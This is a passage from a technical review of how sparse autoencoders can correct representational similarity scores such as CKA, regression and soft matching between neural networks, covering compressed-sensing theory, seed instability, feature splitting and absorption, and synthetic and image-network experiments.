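A CKA of 0.04 for two systems with identical features can be accurate as a measure of how well their linear readouts agree. A linear readout from a heavily compressed system picks up interference from many other features, and this interference differs between the systems, so their readouts disagree. That disagreement matters to a neuroscientist who wants to know whether a later brain area could extract the same signals with a weighted sum. Regression has an equally direct meaning, since it measures how much of one system's activity can be linearly predicted from the other's.

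Neither quantity measures how many features the two systems share. A later stage that uses sparsity, even one as simple as the thresholded readout in the cat and wheel example, can recover features that a purely linear stage would fail to separate. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend extracting the features from each system first and computing the alignment score on those. How useful this is depends on how well a sparse autoencoder, or a similar method, can find the features from the neurons' activity alone.

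## How a sparse autoencoder recovers shared features, and where it fails

Recovering features from compressed activity means solving $y=Az$ for $z$ when there are more features than neurons. With 1,000 features and 100 neurons, there are 100 equations in 1,000 unknowns, so infinitely many lists of feature values fit the same activity. Compressed sensing finds the right list by looking for a sparse one. This is why sparse codes could correct an alignment score, but the guarantees of compressed sensing hold only under conditions that a trained SAE does not automatically meet.

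### Why sparse features survive compression

In System 1 of the cat, wheel and text example, the three directions sum to zero, so adding the same amount to all three features leaves the activity unchanged. The activity (1, 0) fits a cat at 1 with no wheel or text, but it also fits a cat at 1.5 with a wheel and text at 0.5 each, or no cat with a wheel and text at −1 each. Only the first explanation has a single non-zero value, so anyone who knows that each picture contains at most one feature can discard the others.

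In general, if two different lists, each with at most $k$ non-zero values, produced the same activity, their difference would have at most $2k$ non-zero values and $A$ would map it to zero. The activity therefore determines the features uniquely as long as no combination of up to $2k$ feature directions cancels out. For $k=1$, System 1 meets this condition but System 2 doesn't, because the cat and the text have opposite directions, so a cat at 1 produces the same activity as text at −1. The activity in System 2 distinguishes the cat from the text only because feature values are never negative.

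The restricted isometry property is a stronger requirement, which also rules out combinations that nearly cancel. A matrix has the property for lists with up to $K$ non-zero values if

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2\le\lVert Az\rVert^2\le(1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2$$

for all of them, with a small $\delta$. In words, the compression roughly preserves the length of every sparse list. For lists with two active features and directions of length 1, $\delta$ is simply the largest overlap between two directions, which is 0.5 in System 1 and 1 in System 2.

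Uniqueness alone would be of little practical use, because there are about $2.4\times10^{19}$ ways to choose 8 active features out of 1,000, far too many to try. Emmanuel Candès proved in 2008 that if $\delta$ for lists with up to $2k$ non-zero values is below $\sqrt2-1$, or about 0.41, the true list has the smallest sum of absolute values among all the lists that fit the activity. Standard optimisation methods find that list quickly. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since System 1 violates it at $k=1$ and minimising the sum still recovers single features there.

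### Perfect recovery and its conditions

Longon and colleagues apply this theory to alignment. If two systems represent the same sparse features and both mixing matrices have the restricted isometry property, an exact recovery method applied to each system returns the same table $Z$, apart from the order of the features. Every recovered feature in one system then has a correlation of 1 with a feature in the other, so the matching score is 1, however low the score on neurons was.

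Their statement needs a small correction because the restricted isometry property has to hold for lists with $2K$ active features, and they require it only for $K$. For example, when $K=1$, two features with identical directions would meet their condition, but no method could tell them apart.

The result also assumes the mixing matrix is known. An SAE has to learn the feature directions from activity alone, a separate problem called dictionary learning. The table lists everything the perfect score depends on.

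| Condition | What it depends on | Does SAE training ensure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Activity is a weighted sum of features, at most $k$ of them active | The network | No |
| No sparse combination of directions nearly cancels | The network | No |
| Both systems have the same features | The networks being compared | No, and this is what the score should measure |
| The dictionary contains the true directions | The data and the training run | No |
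| Each code is the correct sparse solution for that dictionary | The encoder | No |

Dictionary learning can fail in principle when two features always occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that no method trained only to reconstruct the activity can reliably separate such features without further assumptions. If every picture of a wheel also contained a road, a single latent for their combined direction would reconstruct the activity just as well as two separate latents. Two networks could both learn this combined latent and match perfectly on it, but the score would count one shared feature instead of two.

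*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which two SAEs trained on different amounts of data from one network learn the same dictionary. Both runs must have the same objective and enough data to represent the full distribution, training must reach the best solution, and that solution must be unique apart from the order of the latents. More data reduces sampling error, but it cannot make the solution unique if several dictionaries are equally good.

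### What the nonlinearity adds to a regression score

An SAE computes its code from the neurons, so the code cannot contain more information about a stimulus than the neurons do. The code can still raise a regression score, because regression uses only the information that a weighted sum can extract.

The linear part of the encoder contributes nothing to this. Its provisional values are $W_{\text{enc}}y+b_{\text{enc}}$, and any weighted sum of them is also a weighted sum of the neurons plus a constant. An ordinary regression with an intercept and no penalty on its weights could therefore make the same predictions directly from the neurons. This holds even if the encoder has ten times as many provisional values as neurons, because those values still vary along at most as many independent dimensions as there are neurons.

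The two-neuron systems show the effect of adding the nonlinear step. For pictures that are blank or have one feature, the first neuron of System 2 is 1 for a wheel and 0 otherwise. To predict this from System 1's neurons, the regression must have a constant of zero to be right for the blank picture, a weight of zero on the first neuron for the cat, and a weight of zero on the second for the text, so it also predicts zero for the wheel. The SAE's three provisional values do not help, since they always add up to zero, which makes one of them redundant. But once the SAE keeps only the largest, the wheel latent is 1 for a wheel and 0 otherwise, matching the target exactly. The second neuron of System 2 equals the cat latent minus the text latent, so the regression can now predict both neurons exactly and its score rises to 1.

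This argument applies only to unpenalised regression. Longon and colleagues use ridge regression, which penalises large weights, and a linear re-expression of the neurons can change which solutions the penalty favours. A purely linear encoder can also raise matching scores. In the earlier example, where two neurons carry the sum and the difference of two features, a linear step alone raises the matching score from 0.71 to 1. A rise in the regression score also doesn't prove that the SAE found the right features, because other nonlinear expansions create new dimensions for the regression to use too. Such comparisons therefore need random SAEs as controls.

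### Which side to replace

For regression, only the source has to be replaced with its SAE code, $\hat z_a$. If this code contains the true features in some order, the regression can learn the target's mixing matrix $A_b$ as its weights, because the target's neurons are $A_b$ times those features. This is useful for comparisons with brains, because Longon and colleagues judge that there is too little voxel data to train a reliable SAE for the brain.

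Matching pairs individual units and cannot recombine them. If only one side has a code, each latent represents one feature but must be paired with a neuron that mixes many. Linear CKA lies in between. With white features and a perfect code on one side, that side's Gram matrix is the identity, so one of the two compression factors in the random-mixing formula disappears and the score becomes about $\sqrt{m/(m+n+1)}$. The table below gives the expected scores for two systems that each compress the same 1,000 features into 100 neurons by random mixing.

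| Score | Neurons and neurons | Perfect codes for $a$, neurons of $b$ | Perfect codes for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression $R^2$, from $a$ to $b$ | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 0.09 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Soft matching | At most about 0.08 | At most about 0.08 | 1 |

Replacing the regression target with codes as well would do no harm if the codes were perfect. With real codes, it makes the score hard to interpret because the regression now has to predict something different. If the source misses one feature, a neuron that mixes 50 features remains fairly predictable, but the latent for the missing feature does not, and an average over latents gives that latent as much weight as any other. Longon and colleagues found that regression from codes to codes scored below regression from neurons to neurons in every pair of networks except their largest toy models. They attribute the drop to the reconstruction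 errors of the two SAEs and spurious extra dimensions in their codes. The change of target could also produce this drop, and comparing the two scores cannot separate these explanations.

Liu and colleagues replace the target in another way. Besides the target network's real activity, they predict the SAE's reconstruction of it, which is by construction a sum of a few dictionary directions. They treat this as a positive control, a case where their theory must hold. The reconstruction leaves out whatever the SAE failed to capture, so a high score is only weak evidence that the real activity is in superposition. The comparison relevant to shared features keeps the target's real neurons fixed and changes only the source.

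### Encoding in one pass

Finding the sparsest explanation normally means solving an optimisation problem for every input. An SAE instead learns one fixed function and applies it to every input, which is called amortised inference. The resulting loss of accuracy compared with the best sparse code is called the amortisation gap. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that an SAE cannot avoid this gap when there are more features than neurons and at least two features can be active at once, even when exact recovery is possible.

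To prove this, let $p_{ij}$ be the provisional value of latent $j$ when only feature $i$ is active, with value 1. Latent $j$ must recover feature $j$'s value, so $p_{jj}=1$. Now suppose features $i$ and $j$ are both active with value 1. The encoder computes provisional values linearly, so latent $j$ has the value $p_{jj}+p_{ij}$. This must also equal 1, so $p_{ij}=0$. Repeating the step for every pair gives a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. That table has as many independent dimensions as there are features, while the encoder's outputs have at most as many as there are neurons. O'Neill and colleagues prove this for SAEs that set negative values to zero, but the step for pairs also applies to TopK because it leaves the values it keeps unchanged.

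For example, when a picture shows a cat beside some text, a TopK SAE with $k=2$ selects the right latents but leaves both at half strength, as the simple readout of System 1 did. In a network where the cat's direction overlaps with the wheel's instead, the cat latent would be too weak in a different set of pictures. The two networks' cat latents would then correlate below 1, although both fire for every cat.

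The theorem concerns exact recovery of every possible sparse list, so how much it matters depends on the inputs. O'Neill and colleagues note that earlier results guarantee approximate recovery for most inputs drawn from a suitable distribution, provided the encoder starts close to the true dictionary. In their synthetic data, with 16 features, 8 neurons and 3 active features, an encoder with an extra hidden layer matched the true features nearly 10% better than the SAE when both had the correct dictionary. Solving the optimisation problem for each input did better still. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, the stronger encoder had only a slight advantage, but classical sparse coding, which optimises each code separately throughout training, beat the others by more than 10%. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) applies the same idea to vision SAEs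 and adds that closing the gap requires an encoder that is both expressive enough and trained well enough.

A stronger encoder is the obvious remedy, but it might compute features that the network itself never makes available. Two networks could then look alike because their encoders computed the same features. O'Neill and colleagues consider the usual restriction to simple encoders excessive. On GPT-2, the latents from their stronger encoder had a median interpretability score of 0.83, compared with about 0.6 for the SAE. This is good evidence that stronger encoders can produce meaningful latents, but it does not show whether the network uses them, which matters more for an alignment score.

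### Dictionaries that change with the random seed

Training an SAE twice on the same network can produce two different dictionaries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of TopK SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched the latents of the two SAEs one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if both methods matched it to the same latent in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time (1 means identical directions). The share was 42% for a layer of the small language model Pythia 160M and 30% for Llama 3 8B with a dictionary of 131,000 latents.

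Even across nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in a given SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents had clear meanings, so they were not all noise. Overlap between SAEs fell with larger dictionaries and larger $k$, and rose with longer training. At the same level of sparsity, SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty were more stable across seeds than TopK SAEs.

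Newer estimates of stability range widely. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia 70M with a billion tokens and three seeds. They called a latent stable if its decoder direction had a match of at least 0.7 in both other SAEs, a looser test than Paulo and Belrose's. At $k=64$, 64% of latents passed. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, studied the same layer of the same model with dictionaries twice as large. Without weight regularization, fewer than 2% of their latents met the strict test and fewer than 10% had a decoder match above 0.7. The different criteria cannot explain this gap, so stability must depend heavily on how the SAE is trained.

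| Source | Network and SAE | Test | Latents that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M, 32,768 latents | Encoder and decoder, two seeds | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,000 latents | Encoder and decoder, two seeds | 30% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia 70M, 8,192 latents, $k=64$ | Decoder, three seeds | 64% |
| Lim and colleagues | The same, $k=128$ | Decoder, three seeds | 56% |
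| Lim and colleagues | The same, $k=256$ | Decoder, three seeds | 3.4% |
| Jedryszek and Crook | Pythia 70M, 16,384 latents | Encoder and decoder, three seeds | Under 2% |
| Jedryszek and Crook | The same, with a penalty on large weights | Encoder and decoder, three seeds, live latents only | About 35% |

This is a serious problem for a matching score. When a network is compared with an exact copy of itself, the neurons match with a score of 1. Lim and colleagues found that stable latents and their partners fire on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90. If 64% of latents have such a partner and the rest contribute nothing, the score on the codes is about 0.58. Sparse codes can therefore lower a matching score when the neurons already correspond well. *Position* (2025), which argues that researchers should prioritise consistent features, proposes reporting the average similarity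 between one-to-one matched directions in two dictionaries. A score of this kind, measured on two SAEs of a single network, gives a rough ceiling for comparisons between networks.

Latents that change from seed to seed may affect regression less than matching. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared 96 seeds and found that unstable latents concentrate in fewer dimensions than stable ones, and that different seeds largely reproduce the subspace the unstable latents span. This suggests that the SAEs describe the same part of the activity with different sets of directions. A regression can partly compensate for this by reweighting the latents, whereas matching can't because it compares them individually.

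More training data helps, but an experimenter who watches only the reconstruction loss could stop too early. Ghosh and colleagues compared an SAE on Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. The share of latents with a strict match in the reference rose from 2% after 5 million tokens to 29% after 50 million, though reconstruction was already close to the reference's after 5 million. Longon and colleagues trained their image SAEs on one position per ImageNet picture, or about 1.3 million distinct activity patterns, repeated over 300 passes. Thresholds from language models may not carry over to images, but good reconstruction on that amount of data is weak evidence of a stable dictionary.

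Jedryszek and Crook's remedy is a small penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights, which raised the share of reproducible latents from under 2% to about 35%. It also left about 90% of the latents dead. At $k=40$, only 1,699 of 16,384 remained active, so the number of reproducible latents rose much less than the percentage, from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from an effectively smaller dictionary, but they did not train a small SAE without the penalty to check. In their toy experiments on handwritten digits, starting the decoder as the transpose of the encoder and fixing the length of its directions raised the share of latents with a loose match from about 4% to 48%. The strictly shared fraction stayed below 2% until they added the weight penalty.

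Lim and colleagues predicted which latents are stable from six simple statistics of a single run, without training several SAEs. The best single predictor was how close a latent's direction lies to its neighbours in the dictionary, with closer latents more likely to recur. Keeping only the latents predicted to be stable would probably raise an alignment score, but partly by removing features on which the two networks really differ.

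### Splitting, absorption and missing features

Even a perfectly reproducible SAE might not return a definitive list of features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-2 SAEs with between 768 and 98,304 latents. When latents from a larger SAE were inserted into a smaller one, some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had missed information. Others described information the smaller SAE already captured, but in finer detail. Researchers call this feature splitting. For example, a latent for base64 text can split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded characters.

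Larger SAEs can also combine features. Leask and colleagues imagine a network with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger SAE might have nine latents, one for each combination, and use a single latent for the blue square. The second code is sparser, so training favours it even if the network represents colour and shape separately.

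Suppose we apply one of these SAEs to each of two identical networks, and all nine combinations are equally common. The correlation between "blue" and "blue square" is 0.5, and the soft-matching score is also 0.5. Linear CKA is 0.71. The nine latents predict the six perfectly, since blue, for example, is the sum of the three blue combinations, but the six predict the nine with an $R^2$ of only 0.5. Because the networks are identical, the imperfect scores are due entirely to the choice of dictionary.

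Leask and colleagues tested whether real latents are combinations by training a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of a first one. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into directions related to science, famous people and Germany, among others. Given descriptions of a latent's components, a language model picked the correct latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance of the directions, so many latents may be partly combinations and partly unique.

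The overlap ratio counts shared features, and that count depends on how finely the SAE divides them. Using the same dictionary size and $k$ for both networks makes the comparison fairer but does not make the SAE's features natural units. A different error occurs when both SAEs are too small to represent rare features. The ratio then covers only the common ones and will be too high for two networks that differ mainly in the rare ones.

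Absorption is a subtler failure, in which a general latent stops firing on inputs where a more specific latent already supplies its contribution. Paulo and Belrose give the example of one latent for words starting with L and another for "lion". If the lion latent's direction already includes the component for L, the SAE can reconstruct the word with one active latent instead of two. The L latent then fails to fire on "lion", while the L latent in another network's SAE might fail on "lamp" instead. For a rare feature, if each of the two L latents misses a different fifth of the words it should respond to, their correlation drops from 1 to about 0.75. Regression onto the target's neurons can correct most of this by adding the lion latent's contribution. Training on more data does not reliably reduce absorption, since Ghosh and colleagues often measured less of it in SAEs trained on small amounts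 of data than in the 500-million-token reference.

### Curved features

Some properties do not fit the description of a feature used so far, as one variable with one direction. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that when Llama 3.1 8B represents days of the week, ages, temperatures and colours, its activity lies along curves and curved surfaces, with similar values close together. When they moved the activity smoothly from the typical pattern for Wednesday to that for Thursday, the model's output also changed smoothly, so the shape affects the output.

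An SAE can represent such a curve compactly, with a small group of latents whose directions span the space containing it. It can also tile the curve, giving each stretch its own latent. In synthetic tests, Bhalla and colleagues found the compact solution at intermediate values of $k$. With a small $k$, the SAE broke the curves into pieces, and with a large $k$, it spread each curve over many redundant latents. In real language models, they mostly found an inefficient mixture of compact representation and tiling, which they call dilution.

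Tiling can lower an alignment score even when the neurons agree completely. Suppose two networks both represent hue as a position on a circle, using the same two neurons. Each SAE divides the circle into six equal tiles and has one latent per tile, which is 1 inside the tile and 0 elsewhere, but one SAE's tiles are shifted by half a tile. Each latent then overlaps with two in the other SAE and has a correlation of 0.4 with each, so the matching score on the codes is 0.4 even though every score on the neurons is 1. Replacing only the source's neurons with SAE latents still loses some accuracy. The six latents predict the target's neurons with an $R^2$ of 0.91 because they do not distinguish hues within a tile. Latents with graded values would predict them better.

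Bhalla and colleagues suggest that equivalent tilings explain part of the instability between seeds, since nothing makes two training runs cut a circle at the same points. Lim and colleagues considered whether latents that appear stable might only be nearby directions in the same subspace. They found that matched latents fire on the same tokens, which is evidence against this for those latents. The finding doesn't show how many unmatched latents are alternative tilings of a shared curve. For any that are, a score that compares groups of latents would be more faithful than one that pairs them individually.

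## Tests where the true features are known

In a synthetic test, the experimenter chooses the true features, so they can see which ones two networks share and how well the SAEs recover them. Longon and colleagues did this with small networks and 64 features. Liu and colleagues used 1,024 features and compared SAEs that learned from the true features with SAEs that learned only from the neurons' activity.

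### Small networks with 64 features

Longon and colleagues generated 10.24 million samples. In each one, every feature independently has a 10% chance of taking a random value between 0 and 1, and is otherwise 0, so 6.4 features are active on average. The training loss weights errors on each feature by that feature's importance. These weights follow a power law, and the largest is about nine times the smallest.

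Each network compresses the features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons and then tries to rebuild them with the same weights used in reverse:

$$y=\max(0,\,Az),\qquad \tilde z=A^{\top}y+b.$$

For each size, they trained two networks that differed only in their random starting weights.

Setting negative activities to zero departs from the linear model $y=Az$ behind the score formulas. A feature with a negative weight on a neuron leaves that neuron at zero when it appears alone, but cancels part of another feature's contribution when the two appear together. The step also makes the choice of neuron axes matter, because it acts on each neuron separately. In a purely linear layer, any rotation of the neurons would work equally well, so different neurons across two seeds would be unsurprising. Here some rotations work better than others, so a difference between seeds is more informative.

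The published formula has no such step at the output, which is puzzling because the networks of Elhage and colleagues needed one to store more features than neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest case, in which two sparse features share one dimension. A readout that sets negative values to zero can recover almost all of both features, while any linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. The output of the formula above can vary along no more dimensions than there are neurons, so the loss is smallest when each of the most important features has its own neuron and the rest are ignored. Networks trained from two seeds would then store the same features on differently ordered neurons, and the matching score on neurons would already be 1.

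Both trained 32-neuron networks instead stored nearly all 64 features. Either the formula omits a step at the output, or training stopped at a worse solution. In the second case, the differences between seeds might partly reflect unfinished training.

### Different arrangements of the same features

Longon and colleagues measured the length of each feature's column of weights to find out which features a network stores. A length near 1 indicates a stored feature. They counted a feature as shared if the product of its lengths in the two networks was at least 1, a threshold they call somewhat arbitrary. The length is also a rough guide because it includes negative weights, so a feature with only negative weights could count as stored without ever activating a neuron by itself. Shi and colleagues recommend separate tests for the geometry of the feature directions and for how much of each feature's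 variance a readout recovers.

The number of shared features grew with the size of the networks. Longon and colleagues then compared each neuron's weights on the shared features with those of the neurons in the other network. For almost all neurons, the best match had a correlation below 0.5, so the two networks had arranged the same features differently. The arrangements may still be more similar than the independent ones that the random-mixing formulas assume. With random weights on 64 shared features, the best of 32 candidates would typically have a correlation of about 0.26, which is below the 0.5 threshold.

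Next they trained a TopK SAE with 64 latents on each network, using 80% of the samples, and kept the other two million or so for scoring. Before comparing networks, they found the neuron and the latent that correlated most strongly with each true feature. The latents had the higher average correlation in every network, and the gap grew with network size. Features that a network does not store pull both averages towards zero, which explains why the gap was smallest in the smallest networks.

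This check is the most valuable part of the experiment because it compares the codes with the true features instead of with another network. A higher alignment score alone could come from two SAEs that distort their networks in the same way.

### Matching scores at three sizes

Replacing neurons with codes on both sides raised the soft-matching score sharply at 16 and 32 neurons but lowered it at 8. Semi-matching gave much the same results. The table also includes regression scores from codes to codes.

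| Neurons | Latents per neuron | Features stored by both networks | Soft matching: codes compared with neurons | Regression: codes to codes compared with neurons to neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | Few | Lower | Lower |
| 16 | 4 | More | Much higher | Lower |
| 32 | 2 | Nearly all 64 | Much higher, approaching 1 | Higher |

At 32 neurons, the correct score is close to 1, because the two networks store nearly the same features. The codes scored close to that, so here the higher score is also the more faithful one. Longon and colleagues attribute the remaining shortfall to reconstruction errors and to limits on what an SAE can separate. One such limit is that TopK keeps the same number of latents for every input, while the number of active features varies. With $k=6$, for example, the number of latents would match the number of active features on only 17% of inputs and would be too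 small on 46%.

They suspect that the score fell at 8 neurons because the two networks had few features in common. If so, the lower score would be accurate. Suppose the codes are perfect and each network stores the same number of uncorrelated features. Soft matching then pairs each shared feature with its copy, at a correlation of 1, and each remaining feature with an unrelated one, at a correlation of 0, so the score equals the overlap ratio. For example, two networks that each store 12 features and share 4 should score 0.33.

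But low overlap also reduces the score on neurons. If those two networks mixed their features at random, a neuron's best match among the other network's eight neurons would have a correlation of only about 0.24, so perfect codes would still score higher than the neurons. The codes could score lower only if the neurons matched unusually well or the codes were poor.

Neurons could match unusually well if both networks had some neurons dedicated to the same important features. For example, four of the eight neurons in each network might be dedicated to the same four features, while the other four represent eight features that the networks don't share. The neurons would then score 0.5 and perfect codes would score 0.33, which is the correct score because four of each network's twelve features are shared. The comparison of weights is evidence against this, though, because two neurons dedicated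 to the same feature would match almost perfectly, and nearly all the best matches were below 0.5.

Poor codes seem the more likely cause. Every SAE had 64 latents, regardless of how many features its network stored. Deleting dead latents does not fix this, because surplus latents that still fire have to represent fragments or blends of features, and soft matching gives them as much weight as the others. Comparing two SAEs trained from different seeds on the same 8-neuron network would test this explanation, because only the SAEs could cause a low score.

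The recovery scale from compressed sensing, $k\ln(n/k)$, does not settle the question because it depends on how many features a network stores. For all 64 features, with 6.4 active, the scale is about 15 neurons. The smallest networks have fewer neurons than that, the middle ones have almost exactly that many, and the largest have about twice as many. But a network that stores fewer features needs fewer neurons to keep them recoverable. When each feature is active 10% of the time, the scale is 0.23 neurons per stored feature, so 8 neurons could be enough for about 35 features.

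### Regression from codes to neurons and from codes to codes

The source's codes generally predicted the target's neurons better than the source's own neurons did, as expected from the theory. Longon and colleagues chose their ridge regression penalty from a wide range and reported the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

Even perfect codes could not linearly predict the target's neurons with a correlation of 1, because each neuron computes a weighted sum of features and then sets negative values to zero. For a neuron with a weight of 1 on one feature and −1 on another, the best linear prediction from the true features explains 95% of the variance. For a neuron that mixes a great many features with random signs, it explains about 73%, a correlation of 0.86. A score below 1 from codes to neurons is therefore partly due to how the toy networks work.

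When the target was also made of codes, the score was higher than the neuron baseline only at 32 neurons. Longon and colleagues attribute the drop at the other sizes to compounding reconstruction errors and spurious dimensions. They think matching scores still rise because neurons match so poorly one to one that even an imperfect code is a large improvement.

Compounding errors cannot fully explain the drop, because the source SAE makes the same errors when it predicts neurons, and the codes do better in that case. The cause must also involve the change of target. A small calculation shows that changing the target can cause a drop even when both SAEs are perfect.

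Suppose two networks each store $l$ features in $m$ neurons by random mixing, without setting negative values to zero, and share a fraction $s$ of their features. Perfect codes predict only the shared part of each target neuron, which gives a correlation of $\sqrt{s}$. The source network's neurons capture only a fraction $m/l$ of that shared part, so their correlation is $\sqrt{s\,m/l}$. When codes predict codes, the correlation is 1 for latents of shared features and 0 for the others, so the average is $s$. The table gives the three scores for networks with two features per neuron.

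| Share of features in common | Neurons to neurons | Codes to neurons | Codes to codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Codes predicting codes score lower than neurons predicting neurons whenever $s$ is smaller than $m/l$. At 32 neurons, $m/l$ is about 0.5 and the networks share nearly all their features, so the score should rise, and it did. The smaller networks overlapped less, so their scores could drop without any SAE error. The drop when codes predict codes might then reflect missing features fairly accurately, while the higher score when codes predict neurons partly hides them. The model also supports the explanation of why matching behaves differently. Matching and regression give the same score, $s$, on perfect codes, but randomly mixed neurons score far lower on matching, so matching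 has much more to gain from replacing neurons with codes.

Spurious latents may also have lowered the score, since the networks where it fell had the largest surplus of latents over stored features. Network size changed this surplus, the overlap and the compression together. Because the true features are known, an experimenter could separate these causes by first removing target latents that match no true feature, which would eliminate the effect of spurious latents, and then removing those for unshared features, which would eliminate the effect of low overlap. Any remaining shortfall would come from errors in recovering the shared features.

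### Learned compression of 1,024 features

The simulations of Liu and colleagues with random mixing matrices left two gaps. Independent random matrices are the worst case for alignment, and the simulations did not include a practical method for recovering the features. They therefore trained the mixing matrix and an encoder together:

$$y=Az,\qquad \hat z=\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,y+b_{\text{enc}}),$$

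with the loss $\lVert z-\hat z\rVert^2$. They call this a supervised SAE, because it learns from the true features. An ordinary SAE takes a network's activity as given, whereas here training also shapes the activity so that this particular encoder can decode it.

Each sample contains 1,024 features, of which exactly 32 or 64 are active. The recovery scale $k\ln(n/k)$ is about 111 neurons for 32 active features and 177 for 64. Liu and colleagues trained pairs of these systems from different seeds at many widths, using 8,192 samples and 50 seeds. They measured how much of the variance in one system's neurons could be predicted from the other system's neurons, and then from its recovered features.

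The score on neurons fell steadily as the number of neurons shrank, but the score from recovered features to neurons stayed near 1 until that number fell below the recovery scale. A single linear step followed by TopK can therefore recover features from tightly compressed activity, even though O'Neill and colleagues proved that such an encoder cannot be exact for every possible input. A linear readout alone would need far more neurons. According to Shi and colleagues, the number it needs grows almost as fast as the square of the number of active features. For 32 active features, that square is 1,024, which is as many neurons as there are features.

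The way the simulation generates its features makes recovery easier. As in the random-mixing simulations, it keeps only the largest values in each sample. When it keeps 32 or 64 of 1,024 values, almost all of them are above 0.97 or 0.94 respectively, so an active feature is effectively just on. The encoder only has to identify which features are active, and TopK is given the number of active features in advance. But in the 64-feature networks, an active feature can have any value between 0 and 1, and interference from other features can hide a weak one.

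Learning the compression fills the second gap but not the first. All 1,024 features are equally common, equally important and almost uncorrelated, so training doesn't favor placing any particular two of them close together. By symmetry, the neurons of two trained systems should predict each other about as badly as under random mixing, with an $R^2$ of roughly 0.11 at 111 neurons and 0.17 at 177. Testing whether real training leads two networks to related arrangements would require features that differ in frequency or tend to occur together.

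### The cost of finding the features without help

Liu and colleagues then trained ordinary TopK SAEs on the neurons' activity alone. They set the number of latents (1,024) and $k$ to the correct values and trained for a million steps. The SAEs' score was much higher than the score on neurons and, above the recovery scale, came close to that of the supervised SAEs. Below that scale, all the scores declined.

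They interpret the gap between the supervised and unsupervised curves as the loss from having to identify the features from activity alone. But as they describe the measurements, the target also changes: recovered features predict the other system's neurons in the supervised test, while one SAE's latents predict another's in the unsupervised test. If each unsupervised SAE recovers 90% of the features, the two miss features independently of each other, and the remaining latents are unpredictable, then predicting neurons would give an $R^2$ of 0.90, but predicting latents would give only 0.81. The change of target would therefore roughly double the gap. The unsupervised SAEs could also be trained on randomly mixed activity as well as on the learned compression, and any resulting difference in the activity would add to the gap. The gap is therefore best read as an upper estimate of the loss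 from learning without the true features, and its small size is encouraging.

Every pair in these SAE simulations shares all its features, so the correct score is always 1 and a higher score is more accurate. The simulations therefore cannot test whether codes score lower when a pair shares fewer features. Liu and colleagues varied the overlap only in their earlier tests on neurons, where they found the reversed rankings. Repeating that experiment on SAE codes would show whether the codes restore the correct order. Among the tests with known features, only the smaller networks of Longon and colleagues combine SAE codes with incomplete overlap, and their overlap changed together with network size.

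### Features of unequal frequency

Both groups used features that are all equally common, which favours the TopK SAE. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) mixed 3,200 known features, with 20 active on average, into 100 neurons, which is very close to the recovery scale of about 102. They gave their SAEs the correct number of latents and the correct average number of active ones. With equally common features, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the feature directions. Three other popular designs recovered almost none, although they explained about two thirds of the variance in the activity.

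In a second test, the features' frequencies ranged from about 1 sample in 16 to 1 in 300,000, which is closer to what researchers find in language models. The TopK SAE now recovered 43% of the features and the other designs 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

This loss would barely lower a regression score. Korznikov and colleagues spread the frequencies evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the most common 43% of the features account for nearly 99% of the total variance. If two networks shared only those common features and each had its own rare ones, their overlap ratio would be 0.43, yet codes that captured just the common features would predict the other network's neurons with an $R^2$ of about 0.99. A score that weights every feature equally would reflect the overlap more accurately, but only if the SAEs also recovered the rare features.

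A more expressive encoder may not solve this. *SynthSAEBench* generates activity from more than 16,000 features that differ in frequency and have correlations and hierarchies among them. Matching-pursuit SAEs, which choose their latents one at a time, reconstructed this activity better by exploiting interference between features, without learning the true ones. Selecting SAEs by reconstruction loss would therefore favor them, although their codes would be no better for counting shared features.

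## Comparing image networks with one another

The true features of trained image networks are unknown, so an experimenter can no longer check the latents against them. Comparing networks that are expected to be similar provides a partial check. Two networks with the same design and training data probably share most of their features, so a faithful similarity score for them should be high. The right score is much less certain for networks that learned different tasks.

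### Two seeds of the same network

Longon and colleagues trained two pairs of image classifiers on ImageNet. The networks in each pair differed only in their random starting weights. One pair used ResNet50, a 50-layer convolutional network, and the other used ViT-B/16, a transformer that cuts each image into patches 16 pixels wide. They compared the networks at an intermediate layer and at a deep layer, using a separate TopK SAE for each network and layer. They computed scores on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, which neither the networks nor the SAEs had seen in training.

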